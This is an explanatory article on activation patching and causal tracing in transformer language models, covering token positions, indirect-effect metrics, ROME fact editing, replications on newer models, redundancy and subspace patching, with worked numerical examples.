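# Token positions in activation patching and causal tracing

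## Token positions and how activation patching works

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network a particular output depends on. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its internal states, then runs it on a second input and overwrites one state with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts towards what the first input produced, the copied state carried information that matters for the difference between the two outputs. Causal tracing, the best-known variety, starts from a run on a damaged input and restores intact states one at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study how a language model recalls facts.

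Researchers usually show the results as a grid, with the model's layers on one axis and the prompt's tokens on the other. Reading the grid as a map of where information is located assumes that information has a place in the sequence. The structure of an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, gives good reasons to assume this. Those reasons are weaker for models that compress earlier text into one memory or recompute every position many times before answering.

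### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, the pieces into which its software cuts a text. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer name can take several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Other models cut it differently. A token's position is its place in the input sequence.

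The model turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Older models then add a second vector that encodes the token's position, while most current ones bring in the position later, inside the attention step. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the grid for a twelve-token prompt has 12 × 32 = 384 cells, one for each hidden state, not counting the embeddings.

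Each layer contains an attention step and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions. It computes a score for each pair of positions from their two hidden states, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings a weighted mix of information from the other positions into the current one. The MLP transforms each position separately, with no access to its neighbours. Both steps add their result to the vector already there. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the hidden state at position i after layer l is

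h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Attention contributes the term a, and the MLP contributes m. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe it as the main channel between the parts of the model, since later layers work on whatever earlier layers have added. For patching this means that overwriting one hidden state replaces everything the position has accumulated up to that layer, the token's own embedding included.

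In GPT-type models, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at position 5 depends only on tokens 1 to 5. If two prompts begin with the same four tokens, their states at those four positions are identical, and copying them from one run to the other changes nothing. For this reason, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, started at the first token where two programs differed when they patched models processing short Python programs.

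The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. It converts that vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Any information from earlier tokens that affects the prediction must reach the last position through attention. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the last token is "in", so the model needs information from "Eiffel Tower" at that position to predict "Paris". To produce a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the prompt and predicts again.

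### Three runs and a metric

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which runs the same model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt that it answers correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a version with the decisive part damaged or replaced, such as "The Colosseum is in". "Paris" loses most of its probability.
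3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position the researcher overwrites the hidden state with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Suppose we patch a clean state into layer 10 at position 4. From layer 11 onwards, position 4 continues from that state, and every later position can draw on it through attention. Positions 1 to 3 don't change, because the causal mask stops them from attending to later positions. The output of the patched run therefore reflects both the patched state and everything the model later computes from it.

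Comparing runs requires a metric. The simplest is the probability of the clean answer. Another is the logit difference, here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most because the parts of a transformer add to the logits roughly linearly. Probabilities change less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A metric can also use the model's internal vectors instead of its final output. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models assemble a word from its pieces, compares a vector near the end of the model with the vector that a successful run produces there.

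### The indirect effect

To compare patches across prompts, researchers usually express the result as a fraction of what the corruption destroyed:

IE = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

IE stands for indirect effect, and P is the probability of the clean answer in each run. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run. The corruption lowered the probability by 0.7 and the patch raised it by 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the probability, and 1 means that it restored the probability to its clean value.

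Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) use this formula in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. Meng and colleagues' original definition uses only the numerator, which would be 0.35 in the example. The two versions can rank models differently. If the clean and corrupted runs of a model differ by only 0.2, a patch that completely restores the clean answer scores 0.2 by the original definition, less than the half-successful patch above. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) normalises because the gap between clean and corrupted runs varies widely across the models it compares.

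Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted values can make a small shift look large when the gap is small. If the clean probability is 0.12 and the corrupted one is 0.10, a shift of one percentage point counts as an indirect effect of 0.5. Abdelsalam and colleagues, who work with logits, checked their results by leaving out pairs with a gap below 0.10. The fraction can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when a patch pushes the model further from the clean answer, and exceeds 1 when the patched run favours that answer more strongly than the clean run did.

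The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which also affects their health. The part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin is indirect, and the rest is direct. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin. Changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to the probability of "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. To measure how much of this change ran through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man". Activation patching replaces a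 hidden state in the same way.

### Corrupting the prompt and choosing a direction

The corrupted prompt can come from noise or from a swap. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This works on any single prompt and never changes its length. But noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training, and it supplies no specific wrong answer, such as "Rome", to use in a logit difference.

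A swap replaces the key tokens with comparable ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so that the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps, partly because the two types of corruption can produce noticeably different maps of the same model. The replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original.

Swaps also let the researcher choose what to trace. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" identifies the states that represent the landmark. Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies the states that represent the prompt's language, and pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" identifies those that determine which attribute of the building the model recalls. Copying a state that is the same in both prompts has no effect, even if that state is essential to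 the answer, so a patching result always concerns the difference between two particular prompts.

The patch can go in either direction. Causal tracing uses denoising, which puts clean states into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts corrupted states into a clean run to test whether the clean states were necessary.

Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run and corrupting the same state in a clean run can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a component matters. If the answer requires components A and B together, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone destroys the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, while corrupting A has no effect because B still produces the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda note that both arrangements occur in real transformers, where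 one attention head may depend on an earlier one and backup heads may take over when another fails. So a blank cell in a map made by restoring clean states is weak evidence that the state plays no part.

### From single patches to a heat map

Each patch tests one cell of the grid, so the researcher repeats the patched run for every layer and position. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe this as a loop that copies one clean activation into the corrupted run, lets the model finish, records the output, and moves on to the next activation. The twelve-token prompt in a 32-layer model requires 384 patched runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Compute grows in proportion to the number of states tested, so for large sweeps researchers often screen with gradients, which approximate the effect of many patches at once. Colouring each cell by its indirect effect produces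 a heat map. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count the letters in a word, computes its recovery fraction this way for each layer and token position.

Some parts of the map show a large effect regardless of what the model has learned. If the prompts differ in a single token, restoring that token's embedding turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so the indirect effect is exactly 1. Restoring the final layer at the last position reproduces the clean prediction, which also gives 1. The cells in between are more informative because they can show at which layer the changed token stops mattering and which other positions, if any, matter before the effect moves to the last position. Meng and colleagues found a strong effect among these cells, in the middle layers at the last token of a subject's name.

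A map from Abdelsalam and colleagues shows a similar progression in code. They changed a verbal cue in a Python program from "even" to "odd" but left the executable part unchanged, so the wording contradicted what the program did. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the effect appeared first at the changed word in an early layer, then at the token "0" in the program's test for even numbers, and finally at the last token in the last layers. Across 45 sets of programs and four models, the best layer was typically around layer 2 for the changed region, 10 to 11 for intermediate tokens like the "0", and 23 to 26 for the last token. There was a median of one intermediate token per run, and the best of these tokens typically recovered about half of the gap.

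The "0" token is the same in both programs, but its hidden state in the middle layers carried information about whether the cue read "even" or "odd". Attention had moved that information there from another position. A position in a heat map shows where the model computed a state, but its content may have come from any token up to that point.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, an attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron at that position responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output restores the answer, so a map of patching results would mark the position of "Peace", even though the neuron also depends on information copied from "Nobel".

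A token's embedding contains information only from that token. After one layer of attention, the state at a position may also contain information from any earlier token, but the causal mask blocks information from later ones. When a name spans several tokens, the last token is therefore the first position whose state can contain information from the whole name. For "Colosseum", this is the fourth token.

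### Four assumptions behind the map

To treat the heat map as a map of information, a researcher must make four assumptions, some about the model and some about the choice of prompts.

1. Each position has its own replaceable state. A researcher can overwrite what the model holds at one position and leave the other positions as they were. A model that passed all earlier text on through a single memory of fixed size would violate this, because overwriting the memory after the sixth token would replace the record of all six tokens together. Mamba, the model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, carries earlier tokens forward in a recurrent state of this sort, although it also keeps a separate vector for each token at each layer.

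2. Positions correspond between runs. The state at position 7 in the clean run must play the same part as the state at position 7 in the corrupted run. Swapping the four tokens of "Colosseum" for a name of three tokens breaks the match, since every later token moves up one place. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged text, left deleted and inserted words out of its patching experiments because they change the number of tokens. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, met the same difficulty with one fact in several languages, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) met it with time spans and sums of money of different lengths.

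3. The relevant information sits at few positions. If many positions each hold a small share, no single patch recovers much, and the map stays pale even though the states together determine the answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) has an example of both situations in one model, a transformer that makes predictions from tables instead of text. When the researchers scored the model on one test case, a single position out of 265 recovered 100% of the effect. When they averaged over 64 test cases, none of the 328 positions recovered more than a little.

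4. The model computes each state once per answer. "Layer 10, position 4" then refers to a single vector. For an ordinary transformer the causal mask secures this, because a new token at the end of the text cannot alter the states before it. A masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens over several steps, violates the assumption. Its attention runs in both directions, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, so each token that it fills in can change the states at all other positions in the next step. The same cell of the grid then holds a different vector at every step, and the researcher has to decide which of them to patch.

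## How causal tracing placed factual recall at the last subject token

The idea that a language model recalls a fact at the end of the subject's name comes from an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Meng and colleagues gave the model unfinished statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They treated each fact as a triple of subject (the Space Needle), relation (the city it stands in) and object (Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object from what it learned in training.

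### The experiment on GPT-2 XL

To find facts that the model knew, the researchers let it continue a large set of templates and kept the cases where it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They sampled 1,000 of these texts and cut each one off just before the object. In the clean run, the correct next token had an average probability of 27.0%. They then added noise of three standard deviations to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, running each prompt with ten different noise samples, and the average fell to 8.5%. Noise of one standard deviation barely lowered the probability, which left too small a gap to measure what a restored state could recover.

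With the subject still corrupted, they restored one hidden state at a time. Since prompts differ in length, they averaged the results by each token's role, such as the last subject token or the first token after it, rather than by its position in the sequence. They reported the results as plain differences in probability, and the total gap between the clean and corrupted runs was 18.6 percentage points.

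| Restored in the corrupted run | Position | Layer | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | Centred on 32 | 8.0 |

A single vector in the middle of the network therefore recovered almost half of the gap, although the embeddings of the whole name were still corrupted. The best layer varied between facts. Using the most effective layer for each prompt, instead of layer 15 for all of them, raised the average probability to 19.5%, a gain of 11 points.

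Meng and colleagues called the middle layers at the last subject token the early site. They also found a late site, in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. The late site was expected, since restoring the final-layer vector there necessarily brings back the clean answer. Nothing in the architecture requires a comparable effect several tokens earlier and some thirty layers below the output, so the early site was the new finding.

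The MLP and attention figures were measured more coarsely than the figure for hidden states. Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten consecutive layers at once, from four below the marked layer to five above it. The peak at layer 17 therefore covers layers 13 to 22. When the best ten-layer window was chosen for each fact, restoring its MLP outputs brought the probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean value. No single layer appears to supply the answer, which instead builds up from the contributions of many layers.

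### Severing the MLP path

Restoring a hidden state also changes what later layers compute from it. If restoring a clean state at layer 5 brings back "Seattle", that state may already have contained the answer, or it may only have identified the Space Needle, with later layers adding the city. To tell which, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token during the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token but kept all its later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The restored state could still affect the answer through attention, but not through the later MLPs at that position.

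With the MLPs severed, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs. The low-layer states evidently needed further processing by the MLPs, which was complete by the upper layers. The researchers found no such transition when they severed attention instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in the higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the last token.

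Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the test on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Severing the MLPs again removed much of the effect of early states, and the difference between the normal and severed results shrank after layer 8. They therefore selected layers 3 to 8 as the range where MLPs contribute to recall.

### How the answer reaches the last position

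Causal tracing finds states that are enough to restore an answer, but it does not show how the information reaches the position where the model makes its prediction. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies that route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Its main method, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another over several consecutive layers. If the probability of the answer falls, the model needed information that travels between those positions in those layers.

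Blocking the last position's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and the critical layers for this effect came earlier. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

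Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's state contained by converting it into scores for vocabulary tokens, as the model does with its final vector. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the state at the last token of "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% at the last subject token and stayed well below that at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the last token of the prompt. Zeroing the MLP output of ten early layers at the last subject token cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention output cut it by less than 30%.

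The state at the end of the name thus contains a broad collection of associations, and the model still has to select the one that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of the prompts, some attention layer wrote a vector to the last position whose top-scoring word was the model's eventual answer. In the subject's own state, that same word ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was doing more than copying a finished answer. Geva and colleagues describe the process in three steps:

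1. Early MLPs enrich the state at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention brings the relation to the last position.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state.

Results from the third step suggest that MLPs may not store all the facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. Part of the knowledge may therefore enter the computation only when attention reads the subject's state.

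### Why the end of the name

The causal mask explains much of this pattern. In "The Space Needle", the state at "Needle" is the first that can draw on the whole name, so a lookup that depends on the full name cannot happen earlier. Geva and colleagues examined the last subject token for this reason.

The model could also do the lookup later, since the mask lets "is", "in" and "downtown" attend to the whole name. It probably does the lookup at "Needle" because these models are trained to predict the next token at every position, and information about the Space Needle already helps with the prediction there. The relation has not yet appeared, and the text could go on to the building's city, height or architect, so it is useful to load many attributes at once, as in the first step above.

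If the mask is the reason, an earlier token should matter most in names that are clear from their first word, and in some cases it does. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the decisive token for the maker of Windows Media Player was "Windows", and the last words of the name had little effect. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" did not matter, and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on the title "Madame". The last subject token is the typical site when results are averaged over 1,000 facts, but there are exceptions where an earlier token already determines the answer.

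Other subject tokens also contribute in the ordinary cases. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to the last subject token alone, the share of prompts with an extraction fell from 68.2% to 37.7%. Blocking its attention to all the subject tokens lowered the share further, to 30.2%.

### The position as a key for editing

Meng and colleagues tested their account by trying to change facts at the early site, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, produces an inner vector k, and the second, W, converts k into the output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a memory that links keys to values, where the key k identifies the subject and the value v contains what the model recalls about it.

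Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME takes the key k* from the MLP at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random openings placed before the name so that it does not depend on one context. It then searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's normal output at that token. Finally, it changes the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

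Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the old key now produces the new value. The researchers estimated the matrix C from Wikipedia text. It describes the keys that the layer usually receives and limits how much the edit disturbs them. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

The token position affects the edit only through the key, k*. An MLP's weights are the same at every position, so ROME's edit placing the Space Needle in Paris takes effect wherever the MLP's inner vector is close to k*. This normally happens when the model processes the last token of "Space Needle" in any text.

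In 7,500 test edits on GPT-2 XL, the new object became more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For related subjects whose facts should not have changed, the model preferred the correct object in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Among the tokens and layers tested, edits worked best with keys from the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, near the tracing peak. Edits using keys from earlier or later tokens failed on paraphrases or spread to other subjects. These results support placing factual recall at the last subject token, using a method that adds no noise. However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* points out that the layer with the strongest tracing effect need not be the best one to edit.

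ROME changes one fact in one layer. MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, uses the same token position but spreads each change over the range of layers that the severing test selected. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases with MEMIT and 21.0% with successive ROME edits. Sen Sharma and colleagues later applied tracing and ROME to Mamba, which has no attention.

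### Replications on newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 known facts in each of 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In all four families, early layers at the last subject token had a strong effect. In most GPT and Llama models the effect came mainly from the MLPs, as in the original experiment. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, sometimes larger than that of the MLPs.

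Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but their severing results fit this poorly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, severing the most influential MLP layer removed 83.6% of the effect, compared with 8.3% for the most influential attention layer. They attribute the low figure to attention's ability to route information around a blocked layer, and they point to another test, in which setting early attention outputs to zero reduced the number of subject-related words the model produced. But early attention at the last subject token also brings in the rest of the subject's name. Without it, a model reading "Space Needle" might have "Needle" but not "Space" at that token, and would recall less about the subject even if the MLPs stored every fact. Meng and colleagues suggested something similar for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where early attention also mattered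 more than in GPT-2 XL. They thought models with fewer layers might have to gather the name within one or two layers. But the number of layers can't be the whole explanation, since Choe and colleagues saw no clear attention effect in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found both sites in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and in the diffusion models it compared them with. In Llama and Qwen, the early site recovered between 65% and 86% of the gap on average, depending on the model and its confidence in the clean run. Qwen again showed an early attention effect, but here it was secondary to that of the MLPs.

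Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used a finer method in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* and found that the layers involved in recall were more spread out. They took the states at the subject's tokens after a given layer and copied them into all higher layers, so that later layers could not change them. Across 2,000 facts per model, Llama 3.1 8B could still answer when the copying began, on average, after layer 4.6 of 32, and Qwen3 8B could when it began after layer 8.0 of 36. The work at the subject therefore ends early, as older studies had found. But the smallest set of layers that a fact needed usually contained several, often with gaps between them. In about 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer. The researchers patched all the subject's tokens together, so their results support the subject as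 the place of recall but do not single out its last token.

The choice of facts also affects the results of causal tracing. Many studies reuse the 1,209 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) found that 510 of them probably allow a shortcut, such as guessing that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. In a separate check, they marked 365 as too obscure for the model to have memorised. They built separate sets of prompts for recall, shortcuts and guesses, and traced GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on each. For prompts that required recall, tracing again pointed to the middle MLPs at the last subject token. For shortcuts and guesses, late MLPs at the last token of the prompt mattered most.

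## What a high effect at one position does and does not show

Causal tracing shows that one clean state at the last subject token can restore much of a lost answer. This does not imply that the model needs that state or that the weights acting there store the fact, though researchers often claim both.

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", restoring GPT-2 XL's layer 15 state at "Needle" in the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient for the model to predict "Seattle". Corrupting the same state in the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The storage claim is that the weights of the MLPs in the layers around 15 contain the link between the Space Needle and Seattle.

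Restoring a state can recover the answer without revealing most of the mechanism behind it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored state already includes the results of the clean computation in earlier layers, so restoring one cross-section of a circuit is enough. If a researcher instead corrupts everything outside the circuit, the model keeps its answer only if the whole circuit stays clean.

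To test whether something is necessary, a researcher has to remove it, as Geva and colleagues did with attention knockout. Blocking attention to the last subject token made extraction much rarer but did not stop it, so the token was important, though not strictly necessary.

Neither kind of test establishes which weights store a fact. The model applies the same MLP weights at every position, so a token position only tells us where those weights act during a run.

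### Two positions with the same information

Suppose a prompt names a landmark twice, as in "The Eiffel Tower is tall. The Eiffel Tower is in". By layer 20, the states at the first "Tower" (A) and the second (B) both identify the landmark, and either is enough for the model to predict "Paris" at the last token. Assume that no more information moves from A to B after that layer. The corrupted run damages both mentions. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 if at least one of the two states is clean, and 0.1 if neither is.

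| Run | State A | State B | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | 0.8 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.1 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | Clean | Corrupted | 0.8 |
| Corrupted, with B restored | Corrupted | Clean | 0.8 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | Corrupted | Clean | 0.8 |
| Clean, with B corrupted | Clean | Corrupted | 0.8 |

Restoring either state gives an indirect effect of 1, while corrupting either one alone changes nothing. The probability falls to 0.1 only if both states are corrupted. A researcher who tested only A would therefore conclude that the answer depends on A if they restored it, but that A is irrelevant if they corrupted it.

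The two indirect effects add up to 2, although there is only one gap to recover. If each state had independently supplied half of the answer, they would add up to 1. A total above 1 therefore suggests redundancy, but it can also come from a single chain. If B copies its information from A, restoring A early enough also restores B, so both states show a high effect. Corrupting states in pairs would help distinguish the two cases, but a twelve-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 384 states, which makes 73,536 pairs to test.

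Redundancy in real models is usually less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss. Corrupting the original component then shows only about 30% of its contribution.

### Redundancy in factual recall

Hochman and colleagues found this kind of redundancy across layers. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly into a higher layer and filled the skipped layers with states from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. They made each jump as long as possible, then repeated the step from the layer they had reached.

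The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a step. Of these paths, 33.1% in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. Most facts also had alternative paths, which were longer and ended on average after layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen, roughly ten layers later than the main paths.

The researchers also tested necessity and sufficiency separately. In the necessity test, they let the main path finish and then replaced the subject's states in all higher layers with another subject's. The model failed to give the right answer in over 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that later tokens depend on the subject's positions, although the replacement also supplies a rival answer, such as "English" for Bill Gates. In the sufficiency test, they kept only the finished state and replaced the states in the layers below it with the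 other subject's. The model then failed in 44.5% of cases for Llama and 56.1% for Qwen. Later tokens evidently often read the subject's states at several depths, so one cell of the map can't represent the whole process.

Hochman and colleagues used a greedy search for paths, so they may have missed some. They also don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths in ordinary runs or only when an experiment blocks the main one.

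Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention in Qwen models had a large effect, but severing it had little. Redundancy may also explain this mismatch, because severing early attention would matter little if another component could supply the same information.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of storage

Meng and colleagues supported the storage claim by showing that ROME, their method for rewriting one fact in one MLP layer, worked well near the layers with strong tracing effects. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, then a fact with a strong effect at layer 6 should also be easier to edit at layer 6 than one with a weak effect there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly.

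For every fact and layer, they took the largest tracing effect at any token, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They then edited the fact at one of nine layers and calculated a rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance only to 94.8%.

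ROME's high success rate makes this comparison less informative than it looks. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the rest.

Hase and colleagues' other experiments are harder to dismiss. They used four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the correct answer from a noisy subject. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The maximum was on the noisy-subject task, which most resembles causal tracing. For erasing facts, where the place of storage should matter most, tracing added at most 0.3 points. The result also held for 74 facts whose tracing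 effects were limited to a few layers.

Their explanation is that many layers can hold a fact, though only some do. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. They find this surprising because swapping the layers of a trained transformer badly damages it.

Hase and colleagues also defend causal tracing. Tracing is meant to locate where a model carries information about a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. The best layer for an edit can differ from the layers that normally carry the fact, so a poor match between them does not refute the tracing result. By the same reasoning, a successful edit does not confirm it.

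Their test compares layers and largely doesn't address the choice of token position. ROME works better on average with the last subject token than with other tokens, but they point out that nobody had checked whether this holds for individual facts. We could also expect this advantage regardless of what the weights store, because ROME needs a key that occurs when the text names the subject and seldom otherwise. The last token of "Space Needle" provides one, while a key from "is" would match sentences about many other subjects.

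Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be misleading in a different setting. They tried to make Alpaca-7B answer questions more truthfully by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, heads that a classifier had identified as carrying information about truthfulness worked much better than random ones. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did equally well, and both sets came close to the result of tuning all the heads. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these matched the result of tuning all the heads, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier test.

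An edited fact can also take a different route through the model from the original one. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. They converted the intermediate states into vocabulary scores and found that "South" became the top word only at layer 42 before the edit, whereas "Germany" was the top word from layer 24 after it. This is only one example, but it suggests that ROME added a shortcut to the answer instead of rewriting the old association.

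### Patching only part of a state

A hidden state carries many kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only a subspace, such as a single direction within the vector. They measure how far the clean and corrupted states extend along a unit vector v and change only that part:

h_patched = h_corrupted + (p_clean − p_corrupted) v

where p is the length along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

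A simple example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first unit has no influence on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third transmits the input.

Patching the state for input 5 into a run on input 3, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the state from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This direction therefore appears to be where the network represents its input, although neither unit normally carries the input to the output. Replacing the first two units completely gives (5, 0, 3), and the output stays at 3. The patch along one direction changes the output only because it turns a difference in the irrelevant first unit into activity in the dormant second one.

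Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that introduce Mary and John and stop just before naming the person to whom John gives something. The model should answer "Mary", and the patches were meant to move it towards "John". They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. Patching the entire inner vector of the layer-8 MLP did not reduce the difference (−8%), but patching one direction within that vector reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same check on a direction in the residual stream lowered its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

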